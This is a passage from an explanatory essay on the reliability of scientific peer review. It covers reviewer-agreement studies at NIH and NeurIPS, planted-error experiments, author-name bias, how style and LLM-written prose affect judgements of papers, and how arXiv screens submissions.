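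The NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, so they resembled the second set of papers in the example above. That is a simpler explanation for the finding of no agreement than incompetent reviewers. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed the effect with 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. The ICC was 0.37 across all 72, but it fell to zero or close to it when they kept only the best-scoring ones.

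Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers and 0.5 for the average of 12. Because the NIH had eventually funded all the proposals in both this study and the previous one, the two studies show that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, but not whether they can recognise bad ones.

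European Union reviewers look more consistent. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports generally very high agreement in an EU fellowship and training programme. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 later proposals to the same programme. All three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of one another for 25% of the proposals, and every pair of scores differed by more than 10 points for 12%. But reviewers will also seem to agree if they give nearly every proposal a high score, which doesn't help the funder choose between proposals.

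### Two committees for the same papers

A conference provides a better test, because its committees judge weak papers as well as strong ones. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, as organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe repeating it with the 2021 submissions, without telling the committees.

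| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same, if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | 49% | 51% |
| The same, if both chose at random | 75% | 77% |

The share of accepted papers that the other committee refused follows from the overall disagreement rate. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, which makes 401 acceptances. Each of the 203 disputed papers accounts for one of them, so the other committee refused 203 / 401, or 50.6%. More generally, if the committees disagree about a share d of all papers and each accepts a share a, then

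share of accepted papers that the other committee refuses = d / 2a.

"The committees agreed about 77% of papers" and "half of the accepted papers would have changed" describe the same result. If both committees had chosen at random with an acceptance rate a of 22.7%, they would have disagreed about 2a(1 − a), or 35.1%, of the papers. Each would have rejected 1 − a, or 77.3%, of the papers the other accepted. Kappa was about 0.34, so the committees' agreement was roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect.

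The 2014 sample was small, so the true share of accepted papers that would change could have been anywhere from about 38% to 62%. The larger 2021 sample makes it much less likely that the result was due to chance. It also showed no sign that reviewing had become noisier, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

The 23% figure includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and it counts them as agreements. Many were probably clear rejections, but without them the committees disagreed about 203 of 764 papers, or 27%.

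We should judge a quick screen against how often the two committees agreed. Suppose an editor skims the 882 papers and picks about 200, including half of the papers that one committee accepted. The second committee did no better after weeks of work. If the editor sets aside a paper that one committee would have accepted, there is an even chance that another committee would have rejected it too.

Committees agree even less when choosing only the very best papers. NeurIPS picks a few papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. Among the papers that two committees reviewed, one committee chose 29 for these presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Committees also consider how many people a talk would interest, which may be more subjective than whether a paper is good.

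Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the disputed papers whose reviews they had overseen, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in 7% the other one. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

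### Did the scores predict anything?

Committees can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count about seven years later.

Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

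The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Accepted papers had similar scores, which tends to make a correlation harder to detect, as it did with agreement among the NIH proposals, and all were publicized by appearing at NeurIPS. The best predictor of citations was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts more citations.

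They also estimated that half of the variation in a typical reviewer's score was opinion that other reviewers did not share. That share seems too low. If it were right, the averaging formula would give a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' three-reviewer averages. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that reviewers share a little under 30% of the variation. Reviewers on the same committee may have resembled or influenced one another, which would make their shared judgement look more objective than it was. The figure of just under 30% is also closer to what Bornmann and colleagues found at journals.

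### Finding planted errors

Some medical journals have tested reviewers more directly by planting errors in manuscripts. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent about 200 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. On average the reviewers found about a third of the major ones, and two-thirds missed the fact that the results did not support the conclusions. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper for the *BMJ*. The 221 reviewers who replied mentioned two on average, and about one in six mentioned none.

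In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues published the results of a larger test at the BMJ. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the total number of reviewers as 607. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, the reviewers found about three or fewer of the nine major errors.

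The reviewers' verdicts were better than these counts suggest. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and may stop looking. More than half of Baxt's reviewers recommended rejection, and only 15 recommended acceptance. But an author who receives a review that names only one flaw could fix it and send the paper to another journal with the other flaws still in it.

Training has helped little. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who had taken a short course found about one more major error in the next paper than untrained reviewers, but their reports improved only slightly, and the improvement did not last. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on report quality, though the trials varied too much to rule out a modest one. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a later Cochrane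 review of ten controlled trials, which found no clear evidence that any method works.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 18% of statistical results published in psychology journals contain errors.

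Some reviewers do not try to find every error. The 2021 NeurIPS form asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

### Do reviewers notice different things?

Disagreement would matter less if each reviewer caught what the others missed. An editor might choose a statistician and a clinician for the same paper for this reason. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who thought too much agreement was a sign that reviewers "are not properly selected for diversity".

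Suppose each reviewer finds 2.6 of the nine planted major errors, or 29%. If the reviewers notice errors independently, three of them will together miss 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%, and find nearly six of the nine. If they all notice the same obvious errors, three reviewers will find hardly more errors than one would.

Some of the evidence supports Bailar. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. Specialists may know of more issues on which informed people differ, although they may also have received the harder applications. The NeurIPS committees that found faulty proofs had clearly noticed something the other committees had not.

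But much of the disagreement is less useful. Pier's reviewers gave different scores even when they listed the same number of weaknesses, which has nothing to do with noticing different things. If reviewers disagreed mainly because they had noticed different things, discussion should have brought the scores of different panels closer together, and it did not. That is a weak test, because it involved only four panels and a set of similar applications. The NeurIPS chairs' feedback is more persuasive, since they thought nearly half of the splits involved no real disagreement.

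Averaging scores hides useful disagreements between reviewers. If two reviewers like a proof and a third finds a gap in it, an editor should check the gap instead of relying on the average. Similarly, when two committees reviewed the same paper for NeurIPS 2021, the organisers accepted it if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers because of such flaws. In two other cases, the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

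### Drawing lots

A funder could use a partial lottery instead of asking reviewers to rank proposals they cannot tell apart. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and a random draw decides among the rest. Some funders also let reviewers choose a few outstanding proposals to fund before the draw. Forscher and colleagues suggested such a lottery after their NIH study, as did Pier's team.

Reviewers seem able to identify weak work, but they agree less about the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis that put 45% of NeurIPS papers in 2015, and 30% in 2016, in a "messy middle" where reviewers agreed little more than they would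 by chance.

Where scores carry almost no information, a funder loses little by replacing them with a lottery, and reviewers no longer spend time on fine distinctions. A lottery also provides the kind of random check on rejections that MacIver proposed, because the funder can later compare similar projects that it did and did not support.

Erosheva and colleagues object to this argument because the reviewers in these studies scored proposals on a scale meant for everything from terrible to superb. Reviewers might do better if a funder asked them to compare only the best proposals, but scores collected for another purpose can't show whether they would. A lottery is also a way to distribute money and has no use in deciding whether a result is correct.

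Several funders have tried partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and in a survey published in 2020, 63% of the applicants who replied supported this and 25% opposed it. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when a panel cannot separate applications near the funding line. The British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022 and reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. None of these results show whether the chosen projects turn out better or worse.

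### Do reviewers disagree more about unorthodox work?

None of these studies directly compared disagreement about unorthodox and conventional work. The closest evidence comes from NeurIPS 2014, where reviewers gave each paper a quality score and also said whether it was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The correlation between the two committees was 0.55 for quality and 0.27 for impact. Part of that gap may come from the scales, because reviewers had ten options for quality and only two for impact.

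Forscher and colleagues similarly found that reviewers were particularly inconsistent about a proposal's innovation and significance. It would take about 20 reviewers to judge significance with a reliability of 0.5. They agreed most about the investigator, possibly because they could count earlier grants and publications. An outsider with an unusual idea has few of these, so their proposal depends on the judgements that reviewers make least reliably.

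Reviewers can disagree about whether a proposal is innovative without disagreeing more about innovative proposals than about others. Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals were penalized with lower average scores, but this could happen even if every reviewer gave the same low mark.

Disagreement can hurt a proposal even without any such penalty. Suppose a conventional proposal receives 8, 8 and 8 out of 10 and an unusual one receives 10, 10 and 3. The conventional proposal wins with an average of 8 against 7.7, although two of the three reviewers gave the other full marks. In the European programme, proposals averaged 85 points when all three reviewers agreed and 70 when no two did. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a proposal can average close to the maximum only if every reviewer scores it highly.

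## How far do names, polish and mathematics sway a judgement?

When reviewers disagree this much about the work itself, features unrelated to its correctness can affect the verdict more. The author's name is the easiest of these to test, because an experimenter can change it without changing anything else in the paper.

### Twelve papers under invented names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the authors' names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised the article, which ended the review of three articles. The journals rejected eight of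 the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws".

The experiment had no comparison group, since nobody resubmitted the same articles under new names from famous departments, yet people still cite it as evidence that journals are biased against unknown authors. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, pointed out that these journals normally accepted about 20% of submissions, so the one in nine (11%) they accepted in the experiment was not significantly below their usual rate.

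That benchmark is too low, though, because every one of these articles had already passed review once. If reviewers accept a share a of papers and agree with a given kappa, a second reviewer will accept this share of the papers that the first one accepted:

a + kappa × (1 − a).

With an acceptance rate of 20% and the average journal kappa of 0.17, a second verdict would confirm 34% of acceptances. At that rate, ordinary disagreement would leave nine accepted articles with at most one acceptance the second time about 14% of the time. If a second verdict confirmed half of acceptances, as at NeurIPS, this would happen only 2% of the time. So the result probably reflects more than chance, but nine articles are too few to be sure.

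Armstrong thought bias was the best explanation. He noticed that the one accepted article had a common name, Wade Johnston, and a real-sounding institution, the University of North Dakota, although another article from the same university was not accepted. He also regretted that Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality, so other researchers could not examine the papers or the reviews.

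He asked 22 professors who had not yet heard of the study, most of them editors at prestigious journals, to predict its results. On average they expected journals to detect 66% of the articles and reject 42% of the rest. The journals actually detected 25% and rejected 89% of the rest. No journal rejected an article for adding nothing new, even though each had published the same findings at least a year and a half before. This is a problem for Collins's argument that experts know what normally circulates in their field, at least for psychologists with a whole discipline to follow.

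### A Nobel laureate and a research associate

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) report a much larger experiment with a proper comparison. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers who had recently published in finance or a related area to review the paper. The editor showed each of them only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name.

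Some invitations named an author, which could affect who agreed to review. The cleanest comparison therefore uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and who saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
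| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Compared with anonymity, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds of avoiding a "reject" and Inoua's halved them. The names affected more experienced reviewers as much as anyone else. Smith's name also raised the marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could inspect the figures and tables themselves, so they had less reason to rely on a famous author's name there than for data nobody else can inspect, where a reader might reasonably trust it.

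The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Of those who answered, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The gap between Inoua's name and no name could easily be chance. Those who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were also milder, perhaps because researchers who distrust unknown authors had declined. Among them, his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage was significant.

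The experiment used only one paper, and its two authors differ in fame about as much as two economists can, so most names probably matter much less. It also can't separate the effect of fame from that of anything else reviewers inferred from the names, such as nationality. The reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study of peer review, though not what it was testing.

### A conference with both kinds of review

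Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested whether ordinary authors' names affected reviews of real submissions. WSDM is a computing conference on web search and data mining. Its organisers randomly split the 2017 reviewers into a single-blind group, which could see who had written a paper, and a double-blind group, which could not. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

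Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind scores as an estimate of each paper's quality, then checked whether single-blind reviewers' judgements differed from that estimate for certain kinds of author.

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Effect on the odds that a single-blind reviewer was favourable | A paper with a 25% chance would rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one famous author | 81 | × 1.63 | 35% |
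| Top-50 university | 135 | × 1.58 | 35% |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | × 2.10 | 41% |

The single-blind reviewers were no more generous overall, so the extra support for these papers meant less support for others. Papers with a woman among the authors did slightly worse with single-blind reviewers, but the difference was statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with results from other experiments.

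The conference also provided rare evidence of how reviewers triage papers. Before reviewing, each reviewer skimmed the list of titles and "bid" for the papers they wanted. Reviewers who could see the authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who could not, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. They apparently used the names to narrow their choices.

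Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this kind of analysis can find bias where none exists. Suppose papers from famous companies deserve 7 out of 10 on average and other papers deserve 5. One paper from each group gets a 6 from the double-blind reviewers. If half of the variation in scores within each group is noise, the best estimate of what each paper deserves is halfway between its score and its group's average, which is 6.5 for the company's paper and 5.5 for the other. A new reviewer who doesn't know who wrote them will tend to prefer the company's paper, and the analysis would wrongly count that preference as bias.

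In simulations by Stelmakh and colleagues, a test meant to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time could do so half the time or more. The double-blind reviewers at WSDM agreed even less than the simulated ones, which makes the problem worse. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim there was no bias, and their objection does not apply to Huber's experiment, because every reviewer in it read the same paper. Tomkins's odds are best treated as upper estimates for a computing conference.

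An author's institution may also matter less than the author's fame. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment with 4,147 scientists in six disciplines. Each read one abstract attributed to a leading American university, a lesser American one or a lesser one abroad. The affiliation made almost no difference to their ratings. Any average effect was smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. It also had no clear overall effect on whether they would open the full paper, which is the triage decision. But participants had to read the abstract first and nothing depended on their answers, so the experiment could not detect readers who skip work from unfamiliar institutions unread.

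### When a name is evidence

The arithmetic behind Stelmakh's objection also explains why a sensible reader might use a name. If r is the reliability of the reader's own judgement, then

best estimate = r × (reader's score) + (1 − r) × (average for authors of this kind).

If r is 0.5, a reader who gives both papers a 6 should expect the company's paper to be a point better. If r is 0.9, the expected difference is only 0.2. A reader who has looked at a proof for 30 seconds should give the name a lot of weight, provided the groups really do differ, but should ignore it completely after checking every line.

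A name is also more informative about an experiment than about a proof. A proof's whole argument is on the page, but someone reading about an experiment can only guess from the laboratory's track record whether somebody calibrated the instruments and kept the failed runs.

By this formula, even Huber's reviewers had some excuse. A single review has a reliability of only about 0.34, so a reviewer who wanted only to estimate the paper's true quality should have relied heavily on the author's record. But the editor can see the name too. If two reviewers and an editor each double a paper's odds because of its author, the odds rise eightfold. An editor who wants to take the name into account should do so once, after reviewers have judged the text without it.

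The average for a group may also be wrong. Reviewers helped build today's reputations by accepting papers with well-known names on them, so a good record partly results from earlier good records. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

### What blinding can and cannot fix

Hiding the names prevents double counting, and it would have removed the 43-point gap between the rejection rates under Smith's name and Inoua's. Reviewers would still have disagreed, since 48% of those who saw no name wanted to reject the paper.

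Hiding authors' names also doesn't help every disadvantaged author. In the late 1980s the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise her results, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. Authors at middling institutions, foreign authors and those outside universities did better when reviewers could see who they were. Some of the non-academics probably worked at places economists respect, such as central banks, so they were not outsiders in the sense that matters here.

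Newcomers may gain more from hidden names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. People who had not published at a conference before had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see authors' names, after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own rules, and those that hide names may also welcome newcomers in other ways.

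Reviewers can often work out who wrote an anonymous paper. Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost built software that identified who wrote 40–50% of papers, and about 80% when the author had published at least 100 others. Many papers are also on a preprint server before reviewers receive them. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because authors were easy to identify and partly because anonymity kept reviewers from spotting conflicts of interest. An unknown author is harder to identify, but a reviewer who recognises the other authors can guess that this one is unknown.

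Blinding reviewers doesn't help a paper that an editor has already desk-rejected after seeing the author's name. Hiding names from editors during their first skim would address this, but they would lose the information names provide when their own judgement is least reliable.

### An equation that meant nothing

Equations can impress readers who do not understand them. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson recruited 200 people online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They rated the research described in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. The sentence introduced a mathematical model and gave an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to give the abstract with the equation the higher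 rating.

He found the effect among people trained in subjects such as the humanities and social sciences, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. This fits his explanation that people who have not mastered mathematics are in awe of it, although effects are also harder to detect in smaller groups. He did not select specialists in either abstract's subject, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a meaningless equation in an anthropology abstract would sway an anthropologist. A working specialist would also have the rest of the paper and could see that it never uses the equation again.

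Academics seem to think that technical difficulty helps. Armstrong asked 22 professors how various choices would affect a paper's chances at the top journals in their field, on a scale from −2 (large harm) to +2 (large benefit). They rated avoiding simple methods at +0.4, and it was the only bad habit on his list that they expected to help.

Equations can also discourage specialists from reading a paper. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson found in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012) that ecology and evolution papers received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page of main text. Many biologists presumably skipped papers they could not follow quickly. Equations may put off someone deciding what to read next even if they impress someone asked to rate an abstract.

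### Long words

Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) tested whether needlessly complicated wording makes an author seem clever. In one experiment he took application essays for graduate study in English literature and replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest alternatives in a computer thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit applicants whose essays used the longer words.

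Swapping in words from a thesaurus can introduce errors as well as make a text harder to read, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse. He took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced them with shorter ones. Readers judged the author of the simpler version to be more intelligent. Printing an essay in a hard-to-read font also lowered the author's apparent intelligence, which suggests that people blame the writer when reading takes effort.

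His readers were Stanford undergraduates judging the writer's ability, not whether the research was sound. Professors may react differently. Armstrong cited his own 1980 research on management journals as evidence that obscure writing earns an author more prestige. The professors he surveyed two years later disagreed and gave unclear writing a score of −1.1.

The two findings are compatible if readers treat difficulty as a sign of depth only when they expect the subject to be deep. A professor reading a technical paper has reason to expect long words and may attribute the difficulty to the subject, while a student reading a personal essay has no reason to expect them.

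### Judging papers by how they look

In 2010 a computer vision researcher using the pseudonym Carven von Bearnensquash wrote *Paper Gestalt*, a half-serious paper about a program that judged papers in the field only by how their pages looked. It could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting 15% of the good ones. Jia-Bin Huang did the same with a neural network in *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018) and reduced the share of good papers wrongly rejected to 0.4%.

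If a conference received 1,000 submissions, 250 of them good, the 2010 program would remove 375 bad papers and about 38 good ones. Huang's program would also remove 375 bad papers but only one good one, a far better result than that of any human screen in the studies of journals and conferences.

Neither author had a set of rejected submissions, so both used main conference papers as good examples and papers from the smaller workshops held alongside those conferences as bad ones. Workshop papers often describe early work, with fewer results to fill the pages, and may never have been rejected. The programs therefore learned to tell two kinds of publication apart, which is easier than telling good submissions from bad.

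The results also don't show that appearances fooled reviewers. Appearance could predict acceptance even if every reviewer ignored it, because a team with strong results has more to plot and a team that finishes early has time to draw better figures. When Huang ran the classifier on his own paper, it recommended rejection with more than 97% confidence, which shows how little information it had about content.

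Huang also trained a second kind of network to turn bad-looking pages into good-looking ones. It produced only images, with no usable text, but it made the weakness of the cue obvious. Once authors know which features help a paper pass a screen, they can add them without improving the research.

### Prose after ChatGPT

Authors can now do this with their prose as well. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). They asked whether complex writing was still a sign of good research once an LLM could produce such writing.

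To find LLM-assisted papers, they took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then compared how often each word appeared in the original sentences and in the rewritten ones. For any later abstract, they estimated the share of LLM-modified sentences, α, that best explained its words, using

P(words) = (1 − α) × P(words in human writing) + α × P(words in LLM writing).

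Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 9% of LLM sentences. If 5% of the sentences in a large collection contain it, about half of the collection is probably LLM-written. A single abstract has few sentences, so the method has to combine evidence from many words. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if α, the estimated share of LLM-written sentences, was above 0.1.

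They measured complexity by reversing the sign of a standard readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about −12. One extra syllable in every ten words raises the score by 8.5 points, about as much as adding eight words to every sentence. The formula scores a necessary technical term the same as a pompous one with as many syllables.

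The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance in LLM-assisted papers. The pattern appeared on all three servers, and also when the researchers measured complexity by syllables alone or counted promotional words.

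Publication is a slow and imperfect measure. A preprint from May 2024 had only weeks to get published, and a good paper that spent two years in review would count as a failure. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for field and month of posting, then looked at peer review scores, which don't depend on waiting for publication. They used about 28,000 public reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, including rejected ones, and the scores showed the same reversal.

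### What the reversal means

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak research, but their data only partly support this. The reviewers who decided on publication and those who scored the ICLR papers both rated the complex LLM-assisted papers lower, so the language did not fool them on average. Someone who reads only the abstract is at greater risk of being misled.

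They also say they did not establish cause and effect, and several other explanations would fit. LLM text was more complex than human text on average, so where an LLM-assisted paper scored high for complexity, its authors may have let the model write most of the abstract. Those authors may also have taken less care over the research. Reviewers may have recognised the style and marked it down, in which case lower review scores would partly reflect dislike of LLMs.

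The detection method adds uncertainty. It examined only abstracts, and it almost certainly missed authors who edited the model's output heavily. Its estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, in a sample of arXiv papers, and at between 0.15 and 0.30 with those of another published method, depending on the server. If careful authors edit more, the method will have classified many good LLM-assisted papers as human-written, which would make the papers it did flag look worse as a group.

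The data end in June 2024, and the ICLR authors submitted their papers in September 2023. Newer models write differently and will use plain words if asked, so a complicated abstract from an LLM may no longer be a bad sign in late 2026. The loss of the older cue, that complex writing signals quality, is likely to last longer. For a reader who can't tell which papers were written with LLMs, the positive relationship between complexity and quality in papers written without them and the negative one in papers written with them increasingly cancel out as LLM use grows. Complexity is then a poor guide to quality, as Spence's model predicts.

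Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer rely on fluent English as a cue may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. That would be hardest on the researchers who had gained most from LLMs. After authors with Asian names at Asian institutions began using LLMs, their output rose by an estimated 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv, relative to similar authors who did not use them. For authors with European-sounding names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the estimates ranged from 24% to 46%. Fluent English used to separate these groups, and judging authors by their institution instead would bring back much of the same disadvantage.

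## How do preprint servers screen what they receive?

Preprint servers rely on cues that are quick to check even more than journals do, because they promise speed and do not send papers to reviewers. The largest, arXiv, grew out of a mailing list for physicists that Paul Ginsparg turned into an online archive in 1991. By 2015 it was handling about 100,000 papers a year with fewer than six full-time staff and a group of unpaid moderators. Reyes-Galindo (2016) interviewed Ginsparg and five physics moderators, and explained in *Automating the Horae* how so few staff could handle so many papers.

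### A paper's route through arXiv

At the time of the interviews, a physics paper went through five stages.

1. **Endorsement.** Newcomers needed active authors in the field to vouch for them. arXiv gave authors at recognised institutions much less scrutiny, or none.
2. **Technical checks.** Software looked for faults such as duplicate files or reversed names. Together with the need to use TeX, this stopped most amateurs.
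3. **Text classification.** More software compared the paper's words with those of earlier papers in each subject.
4. **Moderation.** A volunteer specialist could step in. If nobody did, arXiv posted the paper automatically.
5. **Outcome.** The paper appeared in the category its author had chosen or in another one, or arXiv refused it.

Moderators asked whether a competent journal editor would send a paper to referees, and if they were unsure they accepted it. They did not have to decide whether the paper was right. One moderator recalled refusing three to five papers in ten years. An analysis of all physics submissions from July 2014 to June 2015 found that arXiv refused just under 1%.

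The moderators said they looked for familiar names, titles on current topics, the field's usual methods and appropriate references, much as Collins's physicists did. They looked at only a small percentage of abstracts and read very few papers in full. One, who had also edited a journal for more than a decade, described developing a "neural network" that quickly spots bad papers, but had still spent two or three hours on some doubtful ones. Reyes-Galindo chose the five moderators because they were easy to reach. He reported what they said they did, but did not measure how often their cues misled them.

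### A subject sorter that found fringe papers

Ginsparg built the text classifier to save moderators the work of sorting papers. It uses a method called naive Bayes, which gives each subject a score:

score = P(subject) × P(word 1 given subject) × P(word 2 given subject) × …

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others. Suppose "superconductivity" makes up one word in 1,000 in papers on superconductors and one in 100,000 in papers on gravity. Each time it appears, the odds that the paper is about superconductors rise a hundredfold. But if the paper mentions black holes just as often, and that term raises the odds of gravity by the same factor, the two effects cancel and the software can't classify the paper.

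Ginsparg noticed that the papers a subject-sorting program could not place were often fringe science, and wondered how the program could be "seemingly detecting *quality*". One moderator suggested that a paper may fit no category because it has no real content.

A second filter ignored technical terms and counted only the most common words, such as "the" and "of". Their frequencies vary with the field and the author's native language. Fringe papers stood out here too, a result Ginsparg called "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". He attributed it to a particular way of writing that physicists learn from their training and the papers they read, and that outsiders don't reproduce.

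A filter like this could also flag original work. Boudreau, Wang and Teplitskiy all measured novelty by unusual combinations, and the software may be unable to distinguish the first good paper to connect two subjects from one that mixes them at random. The harm is limited because a flag only sends a paper to a person for a closer look. But moderators see the classifier's results before they decide, and arXiv uses their decisions to update the filters. If moderators defer to the software, these updates will reinforce its mistakes. Reyes-Galindo raised this possibility but did not test it.

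### Why "general physics" is a soft rejection

Ginsparg created arXiv's general physics category for credentialed authors whose papers interested none of the existing research communities. The idea came from the American Physical Society, which lets any member speak at its meetings and puts the talks that few physicists want to hear into a general session. arXiv's general mathematics category serves the same purpose.

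Physicists understood arXiv's general physics category to be for inferior papers, although arXiv's website didn't say so. One blog commenter said it was for papers "that no serious physicist would read". If arXiv puts a paper there, anyone can still read and cite it, but the specialists it was written for are unlikely to see it. arXiv can do this without rejecting the paper or finding an error in it.

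The category then becomes a cue for other readers. None of the moderators or journal editors Reyes-Galindo interviewed could imagine an editor rejecting a paper because arXiv had moved it to that category, but some younger researchers feared that editors would.

Reyes-Galindo describes a physicist he calls "Sisyphus", who had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities and had often posted in arXiv's main category for theoretical particle physics. Sisyphus had spent decades applying unusual mathematics to physics. When he submitted a paper that he thought solved a major problem, arXiv refused it. He later admitted that the first version was "glib", so he wrote a longer, more careful one. arXiv refused that too. According to Sisyphus, this was because he had been writing such papers for decades and the referee saw no reason to keep posting them.

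arXiv offered to post the paper if a mainstream journal published it, and he gave up. Later the paper appeared in a conference's proceedings and he tried again. This time arXiv accepted it, but put it in general physics.

A paper by another author used similar mathematics and also ended up in general physics, although its author worked at a well-regarded institution. A scientist who knew the techniques read it for Reyes-Galindo and did not conclude that the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams would make physicists think "crackpot!" The scientist did not say the physics was right, so the case suggests that style can count against an author with good credentials, but not that arXiv lost a correct result. Ginsparg said of the same paper that a transfer to general physics was "not a devastating black mark", but that he would personally have found it very hard to move a paper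 from that institution.

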